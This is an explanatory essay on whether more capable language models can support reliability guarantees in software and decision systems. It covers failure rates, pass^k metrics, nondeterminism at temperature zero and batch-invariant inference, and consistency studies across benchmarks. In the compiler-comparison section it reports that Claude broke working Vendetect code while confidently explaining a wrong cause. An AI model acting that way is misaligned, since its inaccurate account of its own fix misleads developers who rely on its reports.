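# Whether more capable stochastic models can support reliability guarantees in software and decision systems

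## What counts as a reliability guarantee?

A stochastic model is a program that draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are stochastic. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and make routine decisions, where people usually expect a computer to give the same correct result every time. The models have become much more capable, completing harder tasks and succeeding more often on average. It is less clear whether these gains can support a reliability guarantee or only lower a failure rate that someone then has to measure. The answer depends partly on what "guarantee" means.

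An online shop might use a language model to approve or refuse refund requests under a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid. If the model decides 98% of requests correctly and the shop receives 1,000 requests a day, the model makes about 20 mistakes a day.

### How the model decides, and what makes a decision wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the policy and the request as one long text, computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. The probability of a whole response $s$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

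$$\mu(s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid p,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.98 and "refuse" a probability of 0.02 for a valid request. If the shop ran that request many times, the model would refuse it about once in fifty runs. The temperature setting changes these probabilities before the model draws a word. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "refuse" falls from 0.02 to about 0.0004. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model would approve every time. If the model had instead given "refuse" a probability of 0.98, the same settings would have made it wrongly refuse the request more often.

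A decision is wrong only relative to a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for verifying language models, uses a strict kind of specification, a function that reads the complete response and always gives the same response the same verdict. The shop can write such a function for the 30-day limit and the price cap, but it would struggle to write one for "treat customers with damaged goods sympathetically". Harmful text also has no complete formal specification, so *BEAVER* uses a checkable substitute and states its guarantees relative to that.

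The substitute can miss some failures. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested models as customer-service agents that handled retail returns and airline bookings under a written policy. They scored each conversation mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass this comparison and still break the policy, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. A guarantee that the database always ends up correct would not rule out such violations.

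### Three grades of claim

A proved guarantee shows that a property holds in every case it covers, under stated assumptions. The refund model sometimes decides wrongly, so nobody can prove that it always decides correctly. But if an ordinary payment program stands between the model and the bank, an engineer might prove something narrower, that this program never pays out more than the customer spent, whatever the model outputs. That proof would depend on the specification, the tool that checked it and the machine that runs the program. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, point out that even a fully proved program can return a wrong result on a faulty processor, or on hardware that fails intermittently in heat or humidity. It is hard to say how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in practice, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011),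 in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects figures on this.

A probabilistic guarantee is a mathematically derived upper limit on the probability of failure, again under stated assumptions. Suppose the shop runs two models and pays only when both approve. If each model wrongly approves at most 2% of invalid requests, and their errors are independent, the shop will pay at most 0.04% of invalid requests. But the errors may not be independent, because models that learned from similar data may wrongly approve the same requests. The shop could then pay close to 2% of invalid requests.

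Wadhwa and colleagues' method needs no such assumption, though it covers only one prompt at a time. It explores the possible responses, starting with the most probable, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that meet the specification and those that violate it. If the responses found so far that meet it have a total probability of 95% and those that violate it 1%, the remaining 4% is unexplored, so the chance of a violation on that prompt is between 1% and 5%.

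Statistical assurance is an estimate of the failure rate, with a confidence level, from a sample of tests or operation. If the shop checks 1,000 decisions and finds 20 errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate lies between about 1.3% and 3.1%. Establishing a much lower rate takes far more testing. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) gives the conditions for this kind of inference. Each trial must start from a defined state and end in success or failure, its outcome must not depend on earlier trials, and the probability of success must stay the same. The result then holds only for the environment in which the trials took place. A reactor shutdown device that clears its memory after every command can meet these conditions. If a program instead carries a counter from one run to the next and crashes when the counter overflows, its outcomes depend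 on earlier runs. A refund model that kept notes on earlier conversations would raise the same problem.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that real software meets the conditions very often. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure through 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Ladkin replies that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that a statistical model does not usually give confidence about untested inputs. This reply defends the mathematics, but the practical concern remains. A shop that tests its model in spring learns little about how it will handle returns of unwanted presents in January. The test sample has to match the operating distribution, which is the changing mix of inputs the system receives in use.

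Arguments often combine claims of different strengths, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest claim. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues give mathematical limits for a single prompt, but they have to sample prompts to cover a whole population, so their limits for the population hold with 95% confidence.

### Determinism, predictability and correctness

Many organisations would instead ask the shop for a model that treats the same request the same way each time. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, ties reliability guarantees in business to auditing rules that require "deterministic or repeatable behavior". A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same output, whether or not that output is right. A program that refuses every refund is deterministic and predictable, but it wrongly rejects every valid claim.

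A deterministic program can also be unpredictable, in the sense that nobody can tell in advance what it will output. Ladkin and colleagues give two examples in response to an argument they occasionally encounter, that software execution is deterministic and therefore not stochastic, so statistics cannot describe its failures. They take determinism to mean that each statement in a program has a fixed effect on the computer's memory, so the starting memory and the sequence of inputs determine everything that follows. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic in this sense, yet its purpose is to produce numbers that nobody can foresee without running it. Their other example is a program that applies the rule $x \leftarrow \lambda(1-x^2)-1$ a very large number of times and then outputs 1 if $x$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For suitable values of $\lambda$ the sequence is chaotic, so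 a minute difference in the starting value, or a rounding error along the way, can grow until it determines the output, which in practice nobody can predict.

The most important step for the refund model is recognizing that inputs can give a program a failure probability even when the program itself has no randomness. Such a program gets each possible request either always right or always wrong. Customers send requests with varying frequencies, and the share of incoming requests that the program gets wrong is its failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, made much the same point about the word "systematic", which reliability engineers apply to software failures. It means that the same input in the same state triggers the failure every time. The failures that users meet are still unpredictable, because nobody knows the future inputs or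 where the remaining faults are.

Daniels and Tudor object to giving software a failure rate. They argue that its reliability is either 1 or 0, and that engineers should instead look for evidence that it is safe before it enters service. That is a reasonable goal for a small control program. The shop's model is faulty by this standard, but the shop still has to decide whether 20 mistakes a day are tolerable.

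Language models and ordinary programs both fail with some probability on their operating distribution. Ordinary programs are often not deterministic either, since the conditions that Ladkin and colleagues list for determinism rule out databases, clocks and intermittent hardware faults. Randomness therefore does not distinguish the two. The advantage of a conventional program is that each of its statements can have a defined meaning, from which an engineer can argue towards a proof. Anyone comparing models with compilers has to consider this as well as randomness.

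### Two models with the same failure rate

A 2% failure rate does not show how the failures occur. Imagine two versions of the refund model. The gift-card model always refuses valid requests for goods bought with a gift card, which make up 2% of all requests, and handles everything else correctly. This is systematic error, which recurs whenever the same input is repeated. The erratic model makes random errors, with an independent 2% chance of deciding any request wrongly on each run. A test that runs 1,000 requests once each would find about 20 mistakes in both models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such systems. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes well-known benchmarks that allow a single attempt per task for the same reason.

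An engineer can debug the gift-card model by reproducing the failure from a single complaint and comparing a few more to find what the failed requests have in common. The shop can send gift-card purchases to staff during the repair. The erratic model's failures have no such pattern, and when the engineer reruns a failed request, the model usually decides correctly.

Repetition, by contrast, helps only with the erratic model. If the shop runs that model five times and takes the majority decision, the error rate falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 13,000, as long as the runs are independent. Running the gift-card model five times on a gift-card request produces five identical refusals, which might be mistaken for confirmation.

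Two measures capture the difference. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Researchers use it for code generation, where tests can pick out the attempt that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, for jobs such as customer service, where every attempt counts. To estimate them, one runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and averages over tasks:

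$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a request that the model gets right in nine runs out of ten, this estimator gives a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, but this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the corresponding error for pass@k, which the shortcut underestimates.

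| | Gift-card model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single run | 98% | 98% |
| pass@5 | 98% | 99.9999997% |
| pass^5 | 98% | 90.4% |
| Error from variation between runs | none | all |

Over five attempts at the same request, the erratic model has a $1-0.02^5$ chance of being right at least once and a $0.98^5$ chance of being right every time. The gift-card model's chances stay the same because repeating a request doesn't change its result. The models differ in this way only when the same request is repeated. With five different customers chosen at random, either model gets all five right 90.4% of the time. The difference matters when people can try again. A customer with an invalid claim has nearly a 10% chance of at least one approval from the erratic model in five attempts.

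The last row of the table follows a distinction that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws between variation from one question to another and variation among answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a related distinction to score models by the share of their error that comes from inconsistency. The gift-card model would score 0 and the erratic one about 1. Because the score is a share, it does not measure how often a model errs or changes its answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) calculates that a model which answers every question correctly in eight runs out of nine gets the maximum of 1, while a model which gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine gets 0.125. An erratic model whose error rate fell from 2% to 0.2% would still score about 1, although it would change its answer far less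 often.

Real models make both systematic and random errors. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If all its errors had been systematic, the second figure would also have been 61%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have been about 2%. Some of the variation came from the simulated customers, whose wording changed from run to run.

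Suppose the shop buys a more capable model and its mistakes seem to become rare. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) separate the problem of building a dependable system from that of gaining confidence that one has built it. They judged that engineers are more often unable to show that a system meets the strictest requirements than unable to meet them. One such requirement, for civil aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. For stochastic models, we can likewise ask whether greater capability reduces failures and whether anyone can establish that it has reduced them enough.

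## Would removing the randomness give a guarantee?

The shop could try to remove its model's random errors by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. In theory, the same request would then always get the same decision, but language models often vary even at temperature zero because of how servers do the arithmetic. Engineers know how to remove most of this variation, though this slows the model somewhat. Getting the same decision each time helps more with testing and auditing than with correctness.

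### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few digits of the sum.

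Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) rejects a common explanation for the variation. A language model computes its probabilities from many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. According to the common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds up their results differently each time. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results.

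The order changes because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, $a$ to $d$. If the request is alone, the GPU has spare cores, so one core computes $a+b$, another computes $c+d$, and the GPU adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, each core works on whole requests and adds the four numbers in sequence. The same request may therefore produce a slightly different sum. The server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the shop controls only its own requests.

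Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, each of which has limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests in the batch can therefore affect which sub-networks a token reaches.

These differences are usually too small to matter. If the refund model gives "approve" a probability of 0.98, a rounding error will not turn it into a refusal. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change everything it writes afterwards. Such a tie is more likely to occur when the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it decides.

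Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct.

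### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation, in which the GPU adds up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests it is handling. Only three operations in the model involve long sums, so only these need new GPU programs (kernels). The simplest solution for matrix multiplication is to divide up the work the same way for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. The attention step, in which the model weighs the earlier tokens, is harder because its sums grow with the text. The new attention kernel uses a fixed piece size and lets the number of pieces vary, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

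The method makes models slower. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers in the normal way and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after further engineering. The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which the whole batch's throughput fell by 56% when one request that required determinism was added to ten that did not.

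Zhao and colleagues found a faster way to make outputs repeatable. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model writes its answers. In one example, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with this system.

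It is also hard to be sure that a "deterministic" mode is deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. They varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of earlier calculations. They also compared text the model had generated with the same text supplied as a prompt. In each comparison, they checked whether the model's scores for every possible next token were bit-for-bit identical.

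| Program and mode | Exact matches out of 784, Llama 3.1 8B | Exact matches out of 784, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 | 209 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 | 291 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

With one attention kernel, both deterministic modes passed every comparison on Llama and failed most of them on Gemma. With another kernel, SGLang's deterministic mode matched only 402 times on Llama. A mismatch in the last bit may not change an answer, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug. Still, an operator who had tested only Llama would have been wrong to assume that either mode worked on every model.

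Qin and colleagues' own system for running a language model, Vosti, comes with a proved guarantee. One part of the proof shows that the calculation for a request always starts from inputs that depend only on that request's text, and the other shows that the GPU kernels then perform the same operations in the same order. The guarantee holds only if its trusted base is correct, and that base includes the compiler for the GPU kernels and the GPU itself. Qin and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only whether the output repeats, not whether it is correct.

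### What users could get in late 2026

A shop that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could turn on one of these modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta that supported certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. The list of tested models included Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Neither vLLM nor SGLang requires a temperature of zero. If the user supplies a seed, a number from which the program generates its "random" choices, the same prompt and seed should always give the same answer.

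Companies that sell access to their own models offer less. According to Anthropic's documentation, its models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1, and even a temperature of zero on earlier models does not make results fully deterministic. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for sending requests to its models, lists no seed setting. OpenAI has offered one, but its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the settings and an identifier for the server configuration all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even then. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. Anyone who needs identical answers would probably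 have to run the model themselves.

### What reproducibility is good for

LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Rerunning a failed request rarely reproduces the erratic model's mistake. But if the shop has recorded the seed and runs the model deterministically, the failure recurs every time, so an engineer can study it.

Reproducibility also makes changes easier to test. Suppose the shop edits its instructions to the erratic model and reruns 500 old requests to see which decisions change. Because the model has an independent 2% chance of error on each request in each run, about 20 decisions would differ between two runs even without the edit. On a deterministic system with fixed seeds, every difference comes from the edit.

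An auditor might want to confirm that a recorded refusal came from the model and instructions the shop claims to use. *DiFR* explains that if the computation is deterministic, the auditor can run the request again and check for an exact match. But an exact match requires the same software and type of GPU, and real services often use several of each.

Batch-invariant computation has a smaller benefit for statistical assurance. A shop that tests its model on a quiet server will use it on a busy one, but the difference in load doesn't matter if batch size cannot affect the answers.

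### What a reproducible model can still get wrong

Suppose the shop gives each order its own fixed seed. The erratic model will still decide about 2% of requests wrongly, but it will now make the same mistake whenever a customer resends the same request. Over five attempts it would score 98% on both pass@5 and pass^5, like the gift-card model. Because the random errors have become systematic, customers with invalid claims can no longer resend them until one is approved. But a customer with a valid claim also gains nothing by trying again, and the shop gains nothing by taking a majority vote over five runs with the same seed.

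Temperature zero would work better for this model because the correct decision is always the more probable one. It would not help the gift-card model, which would still refuse gift-card customers.

A deterministic model is guaranteed to give the same output only when the input is identical. Two customers making the same request will word it differently, and the model may approve one and refuse the other. Even the same customer could get a different decision by rewording the request. Determinism alone therefore does not ensure that an organisation treats like cases alike.

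The model may also change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in June 2026 the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest". Customers can avoid such changes by choosing a fixed version, but only for as long as the provider keeps it running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that on November 23, 2026, the company gave developers 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who had tested this version would have to test its replacement. Running an open-weight model avoids forced retirement, but Qin and colleagues' guarantee, for example, does not carry over to a new type of GPU or a new compiler version.

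### Are models like compilers?

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that it is a mistake to compare language models to compilers. A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read, such as C, into instructions for a processor, and programmers rarely check these instructions. Some people expect that programmers will soon stop checking code written by language models too, and the engineer reports hearing this comparison repeatedly at a conference. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program; otherwise, it has a bug. A model comes with no such guarantee, and an instruction such as "fix the authentication bug" does not have one precise meaning to preserve.

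The engineer asked three leading models to translate a short C function, which adds 1 to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same translation. It differs from the original when the result is too large for C to store, because Python returns the larger number while C does not define what happens. Randomness cannot explain this difference, because the models agreed. But the example is weaker than it looks, because the Python function returns the same result as the C function for every input on which the C result is defined. The programmer may have relied on what a particular compiler did with larger numbers, but C did not require it. A compiler preserves only the meaning that the language defines, so it too can lose anything else the programmer intended.

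In the second, more damaging example, a developer's copy of Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code, crashed, and the developer asked Claude to repair it. Claude blamed a function that calls itself and rewrote it. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced results. The cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's computer treated as the same file. Claude had broken working code while explaining in detail why it was faulty, and a deterministic Claude could have made the same mistake.

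In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Vivek Haldar, a software engineer who has described language models as compilers, responds to the objection about randomness. He writes that the comparison is about the step up in abstraction from programming languages to ordinary language. He adds that engineers routinely build dependable systems from unpredictable parts, and can do the same with models by writing detailed specifications, testing the output and feeding the results back. Computers already contain many unpredictable parts, such as caches, which keep recently used data close at hand, and garbage collectors, which free unused memory at irregular times.

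Haldar is right that a system can be dependable without every part being deterministic. But in most of his examples, unlike in a language model, engineers have kept the unpredictability from affecting the result. Whether a cache holds a piece of data changes how long a program takes to fetch it, but the program should get the same data either way. Batch-invariant computation does the same for the server by ensuring that other people's requests affect only the speed of an answer, but it does not prevent the model from misreading the request.

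Trail of Bits is right about meaning, but its emphasis on determinism is misplaced. A model that always gave the same output for the same request could still write the wrong program. Randomness wouldn't make a C compiler bad either, if it only chose between correct translations. Statements in a programming language have defined meanings, so an engineer can say what a correct translation is, even for programs nobody has written yet, and can sometimes prove that the compiler produces one. No comparable rule connects an English request to the code a model writes for it.

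The two sides largely agree on what to do. Trail of Bits also wants better tests, and tools that can prove that a model's changes preserve a program's behaviour. Haldar's approach depends on a way to recognise bad outputs, and he considers programming especially suitable because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. In the Vendetect case, failing tests alerted the reviewer, but only someone who knew the program could find the real cause. The refund shop has less evidence of its mistakes, because customers will complain about a wrongful refusal but few will report a refund they should not have received.

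## Do more capable models behave more consistently?

If the shop replaced its refund model with a more capable one, it could expect fewer mistakes, but it would also want to know whether the new model gave the same request the same decision every time. It would also need to know whether the remaining mistakes were ones an engineer could reproduce, like the gift-card model's, or were more like the erratic model's. Researchers who have run models repeatedly on the same tasks reach conflicting answers, largely because they measure different things. Stronger models usually get the same result more often on tasks they can mostly do. Their remaining errors follow no general rule. One strong model may correct most of its failures on a second or third attempt, while another repeats nearly all of them.

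### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the models as agents, which work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They kept 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

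Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it and kept the default settings for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In further runs, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The team also injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agents' tool calls, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded.

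Their measure of outcome consistency starts from $p$, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and averages over all tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency}=\text{average of }(2p-1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or fails in all five, scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. Over many runs, the gift-card model would score 1 and the erratic model 0.92.

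According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, an earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. The scores in the first preprint therefore made agents look less consistent than they were.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy has risen steadily while reliability has improved only a little. In the tracker's combined results, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to rewording and faults, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

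The two scales are hard to compare, though. Twelve of the 15 agents score above 0.9 on robustness, so the reliability score starts high and has little room to rise. The least reliable agent is 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score and the most reliable is 0.13 short, a reduction of more than half. Their failure rates are 83% and 25%. Reliability does lag behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

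Some aspects of reliability improved more than others. Most agents coped well with faults and changed data formats, but rewording an instruction still made several of them fail more often, especially on GAIA. A τ-bench agent can take only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin an entirely different web search.

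Calibration also improved. When recent models report 80% confidence, their success rate is closer to 80% than that of older models. Discrimination is the tendency to report higher confidence on tasks the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. It improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A model's average confidence can therefore match its success rate even if its confidence on individual tasks does little to show which answers are wrong.

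Larger models generally did better on calibration and robustness, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. The tracker's figures partly support this. Its consistency score combines the outcome, the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scores 0.85 for outcomes and 0.63 for the order of its actions. An agent with 28% accuracy scores 0.69 for outcomes and 0.75 for order. The more accurate agent reached the same result more often but varied more in how it got there, which would matter more to someone auditing its actions than to a customer.

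The formula may explain some of the rest. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a model's score can fall as its accuracy rises from very low to moderate, then rise again as its accuracy becomes high. The results for GAIA alone, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, roughly follow this pattern. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, scores 0.84 for outcome consistency. Two agents with accuracy around 34% score only 0.58, and the four most accurate, at 68% to 79%, score 0.83 or 0.84. The pattern is not smooth, since an agent with 63% accuracy scores 0.60.

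Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent design for each benchmark, and another design might have changed the results. They add that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy.

### Separating bias from variance

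Hägele and colleagues considered only the errors. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving incoherently, so they divided each model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For a task on which a model succeeds with probability $p$, the squared-error version of this division is:

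$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

If the model succeeds nine times in ten, its error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all tasks and divide it by the total error. For pass-or-fail tasks, this share is the chance that a rerun will succeed after a failed run. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but the squared-error version gave similar results.

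The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software by agents (SWE-bench). The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one answer to the next, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

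To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by difficulty, which they judged by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about each one. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as models grew. On the hardest questions it rose because larger models reduced bias faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. Bias also fell faster than variance as size increased when they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function.

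This measure is variance's share of the error, so it can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If a stronger model reduces error from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.05 to 0.03, the share rises from 25% to 60% even though variance falls by 40%.

In the GAIA results, whether more capable agents appear more consistent depends on the choice of measure. The least and most accurate agents both score 0.84 for outcome consistency, which implies an average variance of about 0.05 after correcting for the small number of runs. Two other measures can be calculated from that figure.

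| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a rerun succeeds after a failure (variance share of error) | 6% | 24% |
| Chance that a rerun succeeds after a success | 61% | 94% |

Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives the two agents the same consistency score. Hägele and colleagues' measure gives the stronger agent a lower coherence score because its failures are less likely to recur. But if the shop cares about whether an agent that handled a request correctly will do so again, the stronger agent is far more dependable.

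Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that, in every setting, the variance share was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the team compared runs of the same question with reasoning longer than the median against runs with shorter reasoning. The longer runs had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same in both groups.

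Instructing models to reason for longer, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore partly result from errors, since a model may write more on runs where it has already made a mistake.

Variance is easier to remove than bias, so a high variance share is an advantage. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities for the options over groups of $E$ answers. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, while bias did not change. In the example above, averaging ten answers would reduce the stronger model's error from 0.05 to 0.023, but the weaker model's only from 0.20 to 0.155. However, averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it cannot undo each attempt before making the next.

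### Stronger models that vary less

Other researchers have found that more accurate models are also more consistent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times each. The questions require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 81.5%, and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per question over the ten runs. Llama 3.1 70B was right 73.7% of the time and averaged 4.2 sequences. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception to the pattern, as it was slightly less accurate than Llama but more consistent.

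Mehta also found that Claude's errors were more repetitive. Claude followed at most two different sequences of actions on 61% of the questions it usually got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Claude's lower number of errors doesn't fully explain this difference, because these consistently wrong questions made up 10% of the whole set for Claude and 5.5% for Llama. Some were scoring errors. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent errors were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The others were actual mistakes. Claude was right on 86% of the questions it approached consistently, so an operator who took consistency as proof of correctness would still have accepted many wrong answers.

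Strong models can also differ greatly from one another. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 programming tasks. The tasks came from unpublished codebases, so the models could not have seen them in training. The table converts some of the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Failed at first, solved on a later attempt | Never solved |
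|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 32 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 5 | 73 |

Mateega and colleagues conclude that models which solve more than 85% of tasks within five attempts no longer depend much on retries. This describes the two Claude models well. GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks overall, but it failed 12 on the first attempt and solved eight of those on retries. Llama 4 Maverick gained little from retries because it failed nearly every task on every attempt. These counts omit tasks that a model solved on the first attempt but failed later, so they show only part of the variation.

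On one task, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts. Mateega and colleagues suspect that the models built the main function correctly but missed a detail such as the required output format. GPT-5.2 solved the task, but a developer who kept rerunning one of the other three would probably have seen it fall just short again each time.

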